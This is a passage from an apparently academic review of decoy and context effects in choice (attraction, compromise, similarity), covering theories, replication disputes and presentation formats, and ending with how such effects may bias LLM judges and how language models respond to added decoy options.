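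The evidence for the range part is poor. A decoy rated 30 should have helped the target more than one rated 40, but Huber and colleagues found the same 13-point gain for both. Douglas Wedell's 1991 experiments with gambles included a decoy with a smaller prize than either of the other two gambles. This decoy widened the range of prizes, which should have favoured whichever of the two had the smaller prize. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) reports that it had no such effect. Decoys that only one of the gambles dominated did have an effect.

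Under trade-off contrast, which Simonson and Tversky proposed in 1992, people are unsure how much one attribute is worth in terms of another, so they compare the trade-offs among the available options. In Simonson's beer menu, moving from the $1.90 beer rated 65 to the $2.80 beer rated 75 costs 9 cents per point of quality. A shopper may not know whether that is a good price, but can judge it against a third beer. If the third beer costs $3.10 and is also rated 75, moving to it from the $1.90 beer costs 12 cents a point, and 9 cents looks cheap. If it instead costs $2.20 and is rated 65, moving from it to the $2.80 beer costs 6 cents a point, and 9 cents looks expensive. In Simonson's data, both additions shifted choices in the predicted direction.

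This doesn't explain the compromise effect, because an extreme option can offer the same rate of exchange as the other two. An aversion to disadvantages can explain it. Suppose C, T and an extreme option lie in a line, and each step along it adds one unit of detail and removes one unit of brevity. T is one unit better than each neighbour on one attribute and one unit worse on the other, so it has two units of advantage and two of disadvantage. C is one step from T and two from the extreme option, so it has three of each. If people count disadvantages double, T scores 2 − 4 = −2 and C scores 3 − 6 = −3. Both scored −1 when they were the only options, so adding the extreme option puts T ahead. A dominated decoy also helps T, because C has a disadvantage against the decoy and T has none.

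An earlier model, the leaky competing accumulator, relies on this idea in the form of loss aversion. Trueblood and colleagues object that all three effects also appear when people judge which rectangle is largest, where a narrower rectangle is not a loss. They concede that the model might explain these results with a general aversion to disadvantages, but nobody had shown that this version would still fit the consumer data.

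Simonson proposed in 1989 that people who are unsure what they prefer choose the option they can most easily justify. T beats the decoy outright and C doesn't, which gives people a reason to choose T. A middle option is also easy to justify, since it avoids the worst score on either attribute. People who chose compromise options also gave longer accounts of how they had decided, as one would expect if they were looking for reasons. But justification can't be the full explanation, because researchers have reported attraction effects in honeybees, hummingbirds and even slime moulds, according to Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*. It also doesn't predict the similarity effect, since a near-copy of C gives people no new reason to choose T.

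### The multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator

The multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator (MLBA) produces all three effects from one set of comparisons. The model first compares each option with every other, one attribute at a time, and the results determine how quickly support for that option builds up. Each option then starts with a random amount of support and gains more at a steady rate, and the person chooses the first option to reach a threshold.

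The comparison of T with D adds

$$V_{TD}=\sum_{k} e^{-\lambda\,|u_{Tk}-u_{Dk}|}\,(u_{Tk}-u_{Dk})$$

to T's average rate, where $u_{Tk}$ is the subjective value of T on attribute $k$. The exponential is a weight, which shrinks as the gap gets larger. Trueblood and colleagues interpret it as attention, on the grounds that people look for longer at things that are hard to tell apart.

T is at (6, 4), C is at (4, 6), and a decoy that T dominates is at (6, 3.4). If every comparison had the same weight, T and C would each gain 0.6 from the decoy, because T is 0.6 better on the second attribute and C is 2.6 better on the second but 2 worse on the first. With $\lambda=0.5$, T's small advantage keeps most of its weight and contributes 0.44, while C's larger differences lose most of theirs and contribute a net −0.03. T and C are still even when compared with each other, so the decoy puts T ahead.

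The similarity effect needs another assumption, that the weight falls more slowly for advantages than for disadvantages. Trueblood and colleagues suggest that this might reflect confirmation bias. With $\lambda=0.2$ for advantages and 0.4 for disadvantages, T and C each gain 0.44 from their comparison. Adding an exact copy of C gives T another 0.44 but gives C nothing, because C and its copy don't differ. The compromise effect needs a third assumption. Before any comparison, the model adjusts the values so that a balanced option counts for more than a lopsided one with the same total.

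These assumptions can work against each other. With the rates of 0.2 and 0.4 that produced the similarity effect, the dominated decoy adds 0.53 to T and 0.65 to C, which reverses the attraction effect. Trueblood and colleagues obtain all three effects with these two rates, but only by also bending the scale. Tsetsos, Chater and Usher, in *Examining the mechanisms underlying contextual preference reversal*, criticise the model for depending on a "fine balance" between two opposing factors, which small changes in the options can upset.

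The MLBA made a new prediction that the similarity effect would grow when people had longer to think, whereas a rival model predicted that it would shrink if people gave the attributes equal weight. Trueblood and colleagues asked 47 students to decide which of three suspects was most likely to be guilty after seeing the evidence for one, two or five seconds, and another 47 to compare rectangles that they saw for less than a second. The effect grew with time in both experiments. This supports the MLBA only modestly, because in the model the effect grows as random starting points matter less over time, and any theory in which rushed people guess more would predict the same growth.

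Better evidence for pairwise comparison comes from experiments that change which options people can easily compare. In *The Impact of Presentation Order on Attraction and Repulsion Effects in Decision-making*, Evans, Holmes and colleagues showed students three rectangles one at a time. When choices of the decoy are excluded, students chose the target 62% of the time if the order was competitor, decoy, target, and 40% of the time if it was target, decoy, competitor. Evans and colleagues explain this with a version of the MLBA in which people gradually forget earlier comparisons. However, the pattern was almost the same when the decoy was equally inferior to both other rectangles, so much of the difference came from the order rather than from asymmetric dominance.

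In *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects*, Trueblood and colleagues simulated people who spend more time comparing similar options and obtained all three effects. When they spent more time on dissimilar options, the attraction and compromise effects reversed. This suggests why layout might matter, but a theory still has to specify how layout directs attention. Hasan and colleagues note that the standard models start from a list of attribute values and make no predictions about how the way those values are presented affects choices.

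### When the added option is evidence

So far, the shifts have been by-products of how people compare things. Howes and colleagues argue that they can also lead to better choices. Imagine that three options come at random from the same source and that a judge has no idea which is best. Their true values could fall in any of six equally likely orders. The judge then learns that T is better than D, which leaves three:

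- T, then C, then D
- T, then D, then C
- C, then T, then D

Suppose a judge considers every ranking of T, C and a decoy equally likely, then learns that T is better than the decoy. Three rankings remain possible, and T is better than C in two of them, so the probability that T is better than C rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The judge learns nothing comparable about C, because C is better than the decoy on one attribute and worse on the other. A judge who knew the exact value of every option could ignore the decoy, but a less certain judge should take it into account.

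Howes and colleagues turned this into a model of choices between gambles, where a gamble's value is its prize multiplied by the chance of winning. The simulated person roughly estimates each gamble's value and also notes which gamble has the higher chance of winning and which has the larger prize. The simulated person earned more by using both kinds of information than by using the estimates alone. Preferences shifted towards the dominating gamble whenever the estimates contained errors, but not when they were perfect. After fitting, the model reproduced Wedell's results to within about 1.2 percentage points on average, including the lack of an effect for the control decoy.

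The compromise effect follows because, among gambles drawn at random, the middle one is often worth the most. For example, a 50% chance of $50 is worth $25 on average, while a 20% chance of $80 and an 80% chance of $20 are each worth $16. This result depends on multiplying the two attributes, probability and payoff. If value were instead the sum of two attributes with the same symmetrical distribution, being in the middle on both would not indicate quality. It isn't obvious that detail and brevity multiply in the value of a model response. The similarity effect in this model is just vote-splitting between near-copies.

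The argument also depends on where the options come from. If a language model produces three responses independently, T beating D is some evidence that T is good. If an experimenter makes D by padding or damaging T, T will beat D no matter how poor T is, so the win carries no information about T's quality and a judge who knows how D was made should ignore it. Most decoy experiments use planted decoys like this. People may still react to them because using such comparisons to judge options serves them well elsewhere.

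A decoy can also lead people to choose the worse option. In most experiments T and C are about equally valuable, so the choice between them makes little difference. Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, used gambles whose average winnings differed by 0, 3, 6 or 9 points. When the difference was 3 points, decoys still sometimes led people to take the worse gamble. At 6 and 9 points the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. In a version with written descriptions, the effect remained when one gamble was worth 20% more than the other and disappeared when one was worth four times as much as the other.

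The rational account predicts this decline. If the 2-to-1 evidence from the decoy is independent of a judge's own impression, it outweighs an impression that favours C by 3 to 2, but not one that favours C by 3 to 1. Farmer and colleagues therefore argue that a habit can be rational overall even if it sometimes leads to a worse choice. That is a fair defence, though it makes the theory harder to refute with any single bad choice.

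Phantom decoys are a more serious problem. If beating another option is evidence in favour of T, then losing to one should count against T, even if that option can't be chosen. One study of gambles found this effect. But Jonathan Pettibone and Wedell found that phantoms better than the target increased its share in four of five conditions with consumer products. In their second experiment, only 27 of the 262 participants consistently showed the predicted decrease. Howes and colleagues acknowledge the conflict. They also found that their predicted attraction effect weakens sharply when the correlation between the two attributes is below about −0.9, and reverses when the correlation is perfect.

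Evidence that fits the rational account doesn't show that people reason this way. Cao and Tsetsos (2022), in *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice*, reanalysed gambling data from 144 people who saw an unavailable third option. People chose the better gamble more often when that option was close to it but inferior, and less often when the option was superior. Both results agree with Howes and colleagues, but Cao and Tsetsos reproduced them with a different model, in which people distort the information about each attribute while adding it up.

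### Scoring responses separately or reading them together

With language models, whether D can change the comparison between T and C depends first on whether the judge has access to the other responses when it evaluates T. A reward model scores each response without access to the others. If a developer normalises those scores with Luce's rule, the odds of T to C are $e^{\,r_T-r_C}$ in every menu. A larger network or better training data may change the two scores, but adding D still won't change the odds.

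This result requires fixed scores and the standard formula. If a program scores each response separately with some random error and picks the highest score, adding D can change the odds of picking T rather than C, as Yellott's work on random disturbances implies. Near-copies that receive almost the same error would split their wins, like "cat" and "feline". But as long as the errors don't depend on which options are present, each set of scores gives a fixed ranking, so adding D can't raise T's share or change the probability that T ranks above C.

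By contrast, an LLM judge that receives all the responses in one prompt processes the whole text before producing an answer, so D's words can affect how it weighs T against C. In effect, T's score becomes $r_{T\mid M}$, which may vary with the menu, and the odds become $e^{\,r_{T\mid M}-r_{C\mid M}}$. If T and C start with equal scores, a decoy that puts T's score 0.46 above C's changes the odds to 1.58 to 1, the same as in the invented attraction example.

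Joint reading makes such a shift possible but doesn't guarantee it, since a network could learn to ignore D. When a shift does occur, the cause may be position rather than attributes. Placing D at the top of the list moves T and C down, which might change the answer of a judge that favours certain positions. The rational argument could apply to an LLM judge as well as to a person, because it requires only uncertain estimates and options from a common source.

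Some systems show the judge two responses at a time and then rank all of them by number of wins. The judge never sees T, C and the decoy D together, but D can still affect the ranking. Suppose T and C each win half of their comparisons with each other, T always beats D, and C beats D 60% of the time. T then has more wins than C 50% of the time, C has more 30% of the time, and they tie 20% of the time. If a coin toss settles ties, T ranks above C 60% of the time, even though the judge is evenly split when it compares them directly.

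## How reliably do people show these effects?

People often show the attraction effect when choosing between products described by numbers. When they look at photographs, taste drinks or read descriptions instead, the effect usually shrinks or disappears, and sometimes the decoy hurts the option it was meant to help. Researchers have argued much less about the compromise and similarity effects, partly because they have tested those effects less.

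### Choices without numbers

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, listed the products used in earlier experiments and found that nearly all of them came with a number for every attribute. Shoppers rarely have such numbers. Someone buying a television judges the picture by looking at the screens in the shop, not from a rating of 7.3. The researchers therefore ran 19 studies in which people could see, taste or recognise at least one attribute. In each study, some people chose between two options, and others chose from the same two plus an inferior version of one of them. One set of three options was an apple, an orange and a mouldy orange, and another was cherry Kool-Aid, grape Kool-Aid and half-strength grape Kool-Aid.

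None of the 19 studies found a reliable attraction effect. On average, the target's share fell from 52% without a decoy to 46% with one, while the decoys took 6%. The only statistically significant change was a repulsion effect, in which Volvic spring water's share dropped from 70% to 52% when a brand called Duck Fart was also on the menu.

Frederick and colleagues counted an attraction effect only when adding the decoy raised the target's share of all choices, which would violate regularity. This test is stricter than checking whether the odds of choosing the target over the competitor changed. In the hotel study, the target's share fell from 70% to 67% when the decoy was added and took 13% of choices. Among people who chose one of the two original rooms, the target's share rose from 70% to 77%. But the weaker test wouldn't support the attraction effect overall either, because the target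 gained in about six of the studies and lost in about twelve.

A better objection is that many of these decoys were not asymmetrically dominated for the people whose choices they might have changed. For someone who prefers apples, the fresh apple is better than the mouldy orange in both type and condition, so both fresh fruits dominate the decoy. Only people who prefer oranges would see the mouldy orange as better than the apple in any way, and they were already choosing the fresh orange. The same is true of the Kool-Aid and most of the jelly beans.

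The apartment and hotel room studies avoid this problem, because nearly everyone prefers a better view, more space, nicer decor and a lower price. In both studies the target gained about six or seven percentage points relative to the competitor. But only 256 people took part in one and 129 in the other, so gains of that size could easily be due to chance.

### The same options in different formats

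Frederick and colleagues have stronger evidence from choices in which the options stayed the same and only their presentation changed.

| Target | How people learned its quality or odds | Share without decoy | Share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% chance of $516 | Percentage | 14% | 28% |
| 28% chance of $516 | Shaded wheel | 24% | 26% |
| 28% chance of $33 | Percentage | 21% | 37% |
| 28% chance of $33 | Shaded wheel | 34% | 35% |
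| $350 television | Quality rating | 33% | 57% |
| $350 television | Photograph | 53% | 35% |
| $1.20 orange juice | Quality rating | 26% | 56% |
| $1.20 orange juice | Rating and description | 14% | 26% |
| $1.20 orange juice | Description only | 26% | 22% |

In the first gamble study, 507 people chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516. The decoy was a 23% chance of winning $507, which is worse than the second gamble in both respects. It doubled the second gamble's share of choices when people read the odds as percentages, but made almost no difference when they saw the odds as the shaded part of a wheel. A second study, with 791 people and smaller prizes, had nearly the same result. The difference between formats could be due to chance in the first study alone, but that is much less likely when the two studies are combined.

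In a third study, people read the wheels accurately, estimating the chances at 71% and 28% when the true figures were 73% and 28%. People also noticed that the decoy was inferior, since hardly anyone chose it in the first two studies. The wheel made the risky gamble more popular even without a decoy, so the format affected more than how people responded to the decoy. Asking people to write down their estimates before choosing did not restore the attraction effect.

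The television results are less consistent. The marginal repulsion effect with photographs came from a study of 240 people and did not reappear when the researchers repeated the test with 4,033 people browsing the web. So many of these people chose the decoy (13% to 16%) that the researchers had to adjust the figures for random answering. After the adjustment, a decoy still helped the target when quality was shown as a number but made no difference when it was shown as a photograph. In another study, 1,945 people saw photographs, and some rated the picture quality before choosing. Among those who did, the decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41%. Giving a rating may therefore bring back a weak effect, although it didn't for the gambles.

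The orange juice studies are the most relevant to model responses, because their descriptions were in words. They build on a 1987 experiment by Ratneshwar, Shocker and Stewart, who described juice rated 50 out of 100 as having a "medium fresh-orange character" with a faint processed taste. The original experiment found a large attraction effect with ratings alone and none when descriptions accompanied them. When Frederick and colleagues repeated it with 275 people at picnics near Boston, the decoy helped in both cases. They then removed the ratings, kept the descriptions and the prices, and asked 517 more picnickers. The effect vanished. (The counts printed beside the 26% in the last row of the table would make it about 19%, but neither figure implies a reliable rise.)

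This suggests that the numbers produced the effect, even when people also had descriptions. The comparison has some weaknesses. The result for ratings and descriptions together rests on 10 of 70 people choosing the target without a decoy and 18 of 68 with one. Descriptions alone were tested in a separate study, so picnickers were not randomly assigned to a format. People also interpreted the descriptions very differently. When asked to turn them into scores out of 100, only 10% gave three scores that were all within 10 points of the original ratings. Two people reading the same descriptions could therefore face different choices, if one thought the decoy was terrible and the other thought it was nearly as good as the target.

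An earlier experiment by Sankar Sen seemed to show an attraction effect with short written descriptions of restaurants. The target had good food and a bad atmosphere, and its share rose from 38% to 61% when the menu included a decoy. Frederick and colleagues point out that Sen had excluded the people who chose the decoy, 18 of the 46 who saw it. With them included, the target's share is about 37%, almost the same as without the decoy. The target did gain on its competitor among the people who remained, but people who like the decoy may differ from the rest, and excluding them can produce such a gain without anyone changing their mind. In a repeat with 199 people, the target's share was 47% without a decoy and 49% with one.

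Frederick and colleagues also failed to reproduce a famous example with magazine subscriptions. In the original study, 59 business students chose between a web subscription and a more expensive one that included both web and print. Adding a print-only subscription at the same price as the combined one raised the combined subscription's share from 43% to 72%. In the closest replication, with 256 picnickers, its share went from 26% to 23%. The picnickers, who answered in exchange for an ice cream, may have been less attentive than the business students. But inattention can't explain the whole pattern, because other picnickers showed attraction effects when juices were described with numerical ratings.

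Counting these and several smaller studies, Frederick and colleagues found significant attraction effects in four of the five cases where people had only numbers, two of the five where pictures or words accompanied the numbers, and none of the 27 where at least one attribute had no number.

### The dispute over what the failures mean

*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the attraction effect across 23 kinds of product. Only 11 produced it reliably, fewer than the studies should have detected if the effect were generally present. The effect was smaller when pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions distinguished the options. But 11 is more than the four or five expected by chance at the usual significance threshold, which suggests that the effect exists but depends on the circumstances.

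In one of these menus, described by Hasan and colleagues, people chose between Coca-Cola and Sprite, with a drink called "Cola" as the decoy for Coca-Cola. Hasan and colleagues also report that Trendl, Stewart and Mullett found no attraction effect in 2021 when people chose between films by title. Titles remind people of what they already know about a film, so each person has to decide which attributes matter and how good each film is on them.

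Huber, Payne and Puto, whose 1982 experiment started this line of research, replied to Frederick and colleagues in the same journal issue. They listed conditions that can weaken the effect. People may already strongly prefer one of the two main options, or fail to notice that the target dominates the decoy. They may also differ in how they weigh the attributes, or strongly like or dislike the decoy. Many of the natural choices meet at least one of these conditions. For example, a person who dislikes grape flavour will not switch to grape Kool-Aid just because a weaker version is available.

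In *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, Simonson similarly argued that dominance is usually a minor influence on choice, so it is unsurprising when stronger influences hide it or people fail to perceive it. He said that properly designed studies often find the effect, particularly when price is one of the attributes. He also criticised Frederick and colleagues for not following the original experiments closely enough, and thought most of Yang and Lynn's studies had not properly tested asymmetric dominance.

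These replies explain the results for the fruit and the cola well, but those for the gambles less well. In the gambles, people could read the odds, almost never chose the decoy and faced the same options in both formats, and strong feelings about grape flavour or mould played no part. Price was an attribute of the televisions and the orange juice, yet photographs and verbal descriptions still removed the effect. The conditions set out in the replies also support much of the practical criticism. If the effect requires people to be nearly undecided, to agree on what matters and to notice that one option dominates another, it will be absent from many ordinary choices, which is roughly what Frederick and colleagues concluded.

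The conditions are useful if researchers check them before looking at the result, for example by picking a target and competitor that divide people evenly. If researchers bring up the conditions only after an experiment has failed, they can explain away almost any null result.

### A large test with tables and bar charts

Hasan and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments on how presentation affects the attraction effect in choices between products. It was a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data, so publication did not depend on the results. Online, 2,293 people in the United States took part. Of these, 1,996 made 12 choices among three options, and the other 297 chose between two.

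The products were highlighters, paper towels, walking shoes, apartments, laptops and cars, each with two attributes for which higher values were better. Each person saw all six products once as a table of numbers and once as a bar chart. Half the people saw each option as a row, with attributes side by side for easy comparison, and the other half saw each option as a column. The positions of the target, competitor and decoy also varied.

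The relative choice share of the target was about 0.60 overall, so people chose the target one and a half times as often as the competitor. After correction for multiple comparisons, the share was significantly above 0.5 in 23 of the 24 combinations of format, layout and order. In the remaining combination, it was 0.54.

Order mattered more than format or layout. Tables of numbers gave 0.62 and bar charts gave 0.58, while the two layouts gave nearly the same result, 0.602 and 0.603. The layout result contradicts a 2019 finding by Cataldo and Cohen that attraction appears when the layout encourages people to compare one attribute at a time and disappears otherwise. Hasan and colleagues suggest that people in longer experiments may adopt shortcuts that are more sensitive to layout.

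| Option in the middle | Order (T target, C competitor, D decoy) | Relative choice share of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Target | D, T, C | 0.66 |
| Target | C, T, D | 0.61 |
| Decoy | T, D, C | 0.61 |
| Decoy | C, D, T | 0.60 |
| Competitor | D, C, T | 0.57 |
| Competitor | T, C, D | 0.56 |

Hasan and colleagues think that people notice the target's superiority more easily when the decoy is next to it. A slight preference for the middle option would produce much the same pattern. The average is 0.64 with the target in the middle, 0.60 with the decoy there and 0.57 with the competitor there, so the middle position seems to give the target or competitor three or four points. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because, in a row of three, the competitor separates the target from the decoy only when it is in the middle. A middle preference doesn't explain why the first order in the table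 did better than the second. It also can't explain the overall effect, because the target and competitor were in the middle equally often.

Testing regularity requires the number of decoy choices as well as the relative choice share. People with three options made 23,952 choices, of which 22,524 went to a target or a competitor, so about 6% went to decoys. Targets received about 57% of all choices. The two main options in each product took turns as the target. Without decoys, their shares would add up to 100%, so the average target share would be exactly 50%. If no decoy had raised any option's share, the average with decoys could not exceed 50%. At least some of the decoys must therefore have violated regularity, unless the difference is due to chance, which is very unlikely with this many choices.

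The result also depended on the choice of products. Hasan and colleagues reused the highlighters and paper towels from a 2014 experiment by Noguchi and Stewart because both products had produced strong effects there, with relative choice shares of 0.80 and 0.82. In the new experiment, the two together gave 0.61 with bar charts and 0.66 with numbers, while the three products with newly invented attribute values gave only 0.57 and 0.59. Experiments that reuse menus that produced strong effects will therefore tend to overstate the effect for a product picked at random.

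These results are consistent with those for wheels, photographs and descriptions, because every option in this experiment had explicit attribute values, even in the bar charts, where a longer bar meant a better product. Hasan and colleagues say that pictures of fruit may require people to work out the attributes first, which their comparison of tables and charts did not test. Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016), a page of materials from a group that studies data displays, reports a similar finding for scatterplots, with good evidence of attraction in two experiments and an inconclusive result in a third. So attraction does not require digits, but most displays that produced it showed quantities along a scale.

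Presenting options as numbers doesn't guarantee an attraction effect either. Hasan and colleagues mention an experiment by Liu and Trueblood in which people chose between tasks that differed in difficulty and length. The options were in numerical tables much like those Hasan and colleagues used, but the result was a weak repulsion effect.

### Quantities, categories and repulsion

Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, proposed that the attraction effect depends on whether people can perceive an attribute as an amount. One bottle can look twice as large as another, but a green bottle can't look twice as green as a red one. They therefore predicted an attraction effect for attributes like size, and a weaker or reversed effect for attributes like color.

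In the main experiment, 1,493 people imagined buying olive oil and chose between a large bottle and a smaller, cheaper one, both full. The decoy was the same size and price as one of these but held less oil. The table shows the result beside those of three experiments that used attributes such as colour and typeface. The shares in the table exclude people who chose the decoy.

| Target | What was wrong with the decoy | Share without decoy | Share with decoy |
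|---|---|---|---|
| Large bottle of oil | Partly empty | 42.5% | 69.9% |
| Small bottle of oil | Partly empty | 57.5% | 80.1% |
| Scarf fabric | Less attractive pattern | 64.8% | 55.2% |
| Company logo | Uneven spacing between letters | 55.0% | 46.0% |
| Arrow sign | Distorted arrow | 40.3% | 31.5% |

The effect with bottles is large, and it persisted when the researchers added price tags or moved the decoy away from its target. They also found attraction effects with seats on a theatre plan, with the size of the winning area on a pool table, and with real photographic prints that differed in size and sharpness. The large print's share was 57% when the decoy favoured it and 28% when the decoy favoured the small print. An attraction effect can therefore occur even when products are shown as photographs.

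The scarf result is the least convincing of the three repulsion results. After the main choice, people compared the target directly with the decoy, and 577 of the 1,496 preferred the decoy. The researchers removed them and another 100 who had no preference, so the result comes from a selected half of the sample. The logo and sign results don't have this problem. Only 1.5% and 0.2% of those who saw a decoy chose it, so almost all of the nine points the target lost went to the competitor.

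Brendl and colleagues suggest that people see two similar options as members of one category, so the flaw in the worse one makes the better one less appealing too. A badly spaced logo might make the whole typeface seem clumsy. But the logos have the same problem as the fruit. The target and competitor were both evenly spaced and differed only in typeface, so for anyone who preferred the competitor's typeface, the competitor dominated the decoy too. That could explain why there was no attraction effect, but not why the decoy made people less likely to choose the target. The experiments are therefore good evidence of repulsion, but they don't establish that the type of attribute alone determines whether a decoy helps or hurts the target.

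People can show repulsion even when the options' attributes are easy to see as amounts. In *The repulsion effect in preferential choice and its relation to perceptual choice*, Spektor, Kellen and Klauer (2022) used partly filled bars. In one session, the bars showed the two equally likely prizes of a lottery, and people chose the lottery they wanted. In another, they chose the option whose bars were fullest. The 55 participants made 700 choices in each session and showed repulsion in both. Eye tracking showed that they mostly looked at one option at a time. Repulsion was weaker the more they compared the options attribute by attribute.

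Repulsion has also occurred with plain numerical ratings. In an online experiment, 1,643 people each made one choice of a backpack, grill or MP3 player. On one attribute, the target was rated 100 out of 100 and the competitor 90. On the other, the competitor was rated ten points higher than the target. The decoy scored 100 on the first attribute and 10 on the second. Adding it raised the competitor's share by 5 to 18 percentage points, depending on the ratings for the second attribute. One explanation is that when every option is excellent on one attribute, people ignore it and decide on the other, where the competitor wins. Later experiments supported this explanation, as repulsion was stronger when all three options were near the top of the scale on the target's better attribute than when they scored around 70. The evidence is tentative, because in one of these follow-ups the researchers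 discarded 176 of 297 people for failing attention checks.

In *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect*, Rath and Marupudi argue that the contrast between numbers and pictures is superficial. They think a decoy helps the target when people can easily see that the target beats the decoy but find it hard to compare the decoy with the competitor. In Spektor and colleagues' bar displays, they say, the decoy was easy to compare with both the target and the competitor. Their argument develops a remark by Huber, Payne and Puto that a diner should be unsure whether a restaurant's extra ten rating points are worth another $10.

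In the first experiment, people saw three discs with prices on them and looked for the lowest price per unit of area. They had to judge the area by eye, which made the trade-off difficult to work out. The 30 people in the analysis had an average relative choice share of 0.59, a clear attraction effect.

Their second experiment used fractions, which are all numerical but vary in how easy they are to compare. Most people can quickly see that 3/7 is less than 5/7, since the denominators match, but have to think about 3/7 and 4/9. The researchers scored the ease of each comparison using earlier work on how people judge fractions. Among 55 people, the relative choice share was 0.545 when the decoy was much easier to compare with the target than with the competitor. It was 0.507, practically no effect, when the two comparisons were similarly easy. The difference is small but statistically reliable,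 and it would be hard to explain if numbers alone produced attraction. But these tasks had correct answers, so they show how people make mistakes in judging size or value for money. It's less certain that the same rule governs which of two good products people prefer.

Ease of comparison accounts for many of the other findings. People can easily see that one option beats another when an attribute is given in numbers, or when a half-empty bottle is next to a full one of the same size. But ease of comparison doesn't explain the result with the wheels, where people recognised the worse gamble and still didn't choose the better one more often. They may have given the difference little weight, but nobody has shown this.

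### Compromise and similarity

Some of the attraction evidence also bears on the compromise effect. The $339 television was $11 cheaper than the target and the worst juice was 10 cents cheaper, so the target did not strictly dominate either decoy. Both decoys made the target the middle option in price and quality. Frederick and colleagues acknowledge this for the juice, and add that the target was also in the middle of the printed list. The large gains with numerical ratings may therefore be partly compromise effects, in which case the compromise effect also weakened or disappeared when photographs or words replaced the ratings.

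Presentation can also alter the compromise and similarity effects. Hasan and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Chang and Liu that found that changing the layout of numerical information altered the compromise effect. Cataldo and Cohen reported in 2018 that presentation format could reverse the similarity effect. Hasan and colleagues could not reproduce Cataldo and Cohen's later result about layout and attraction, so the similarity finding needs a test as large as that replication attempt.

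Berkowitsch, Scheibehenne and Rieskamp in 2014, and Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote in 2015, also found that attraction and compromise tend to occur together, while similarity is negatively correlated with both. Hasan and colleagues explain that researchers now expect any theory of these effects to reproduce this pattern. The structure of the multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator already produces it.

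Group averages are hard to interpret because people who show a similarity effect can cancel out those who show the opposite effect. An experimenter would need several choices from each person to tell whether this had happened.

The doubts about whether the attraction effect occurs outside numerical tables don't apply to the similarity effect in pooled data. Differences in taste between people can produce the similarity effect on their own, as with "cat" and "feline", but they can't produce the attraction effect.

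### From products to written answers

None of these experiments asked people to compare written answers to a question, so any prediction about model responses is an inference. The closest cases used descriptions of orange juice and restaurants, and both gave null results when people had no quality ratings. A prose answer doesn't come with an accuracy rating such as 70 out of 100, so readers must judge its accuracy themselves, and they may disagree, as the picnickers did about the juice. A dominated response will therefore probably shift preferences less than a dominated row in a table of numbers, and it may not shift them at all.

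However, people can see some features of an answer as amounts, such as its length or the number of steps it lists. If Brendl and colleagues are right, a decoy that differs from the target in length is more likely to produce attraction than one that differs in tone, which has no obvious scale. A clumsy response in the same style as the target might even make that style less appealing, as the badly spaced logo seems to have done.

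Rath and Marupudi's account suggests a different kind of decoy, a response that copies the target except for one wrong date. A reader who spots the error can tell at once that the target is better, but comparing the decoy with a competitor written in another way takes more effort. The same imbalance produced attraction with fractions, and it could do so with prose if readers notice the error. The repulsion results with high ratings suggest an exception when all three responses are almost perfectly accurate. Readers may then stop considering accuracy and choose the shortest or clearest response, regardless of which one the decoy was meant to help.

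Annotation tools sometimes add numbers, either by asking annotators to score each response before ranking them or by showing a score from another system. With the televisions, rating the pictures first brought back a small attraction effect, but with the gambles and the juice, people's own estimates made no difference. Scores from someone else would be more like the ratings in the original experiments, and would be more likely to make the choice depend on the third response.

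## Do language models change their choice when an option is added?

Adding an option often changes how a language model divides its choices between two existing options, even when the model almost never picks the new one. Some of these changes match the attraction, compromise and similarity effects seen in people. Others come from simpler biases, such as choosing the last option listed. Researchers have mostly tested this with short options, such as a price and a quality rating, a line about a job candidate or the name of a category.

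### Prices and quality ratings

In *Instructed to Bias* (2023), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues adapted the 1982 experiment on beer and other products. They asked models to choose between two frying pans, phones, cars or properties, each with a price and a quality rating. They then added a decoy that was 25% or 50% more expensive than the target, 10 to 20 points lower in quality, or both. They varied the prices, the wording and the order of the options, which produced 432 prompts without a decoy and 5,184 with one.

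Their bias score is the target's share of choices with the decoy minus its share without it:

$$\text{bias score}=P(T\mid T,C,D)-P(T\mid T,C).$$

If a model picks the target in 90% of prompts with a decoy and 70% of those without, the score is 0.20. A positive score means regularity fails, so this is the same strict test that Frederick and colleagues applied to people. It can miss changes in the odds.

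The researchers compared pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, with instruction-tuned models, which were trained further on requests and suitable responses. They scored expensive and cheap targets separately.

| Model | Training | Expensive target | Cheaper target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci (GPT-3) | Pretrained | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instruction-tuned | −0.13 | −0.08 |
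| DaVinci-003 | Instruction-tuned, then RLHF | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| T5 | Pretrained | +0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | Instruction-tuned | −0.18 | +0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | Pretrained | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | +0.24 | −0.03 |

Adding a decoy can make a model choose the target more or less often, even within the same model. With a decoy, Mistral-Instruct chose an expensive target 24 percentage points more often but a cheaper one three points less often. Both figures are averages over products, and the effect was statistically significant for only some products. Flan-T5 showed the opposite pattern.

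Option order can explain at least some of the negative scores that look like repulsion. DaVinci picked the last option almost every time. The researchers used every order, so the target came last in half of the pairs and a third of the menus of three. A model that always picks the last option would therefore score 1/3 − 1/2, or −0.17, whatever the products were. DaVinci's scores were −0.15 and −0.17.

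Flan-T5's −0.18 has a different cause. The model chose the expensive target in nearly 100% of the pairs, so a decoy could hardly raise that share. When the researchers added an even more expensive decoy, some of the model's choices moved to it, which reflects a tendency to choose higher prices rather than repulsion.

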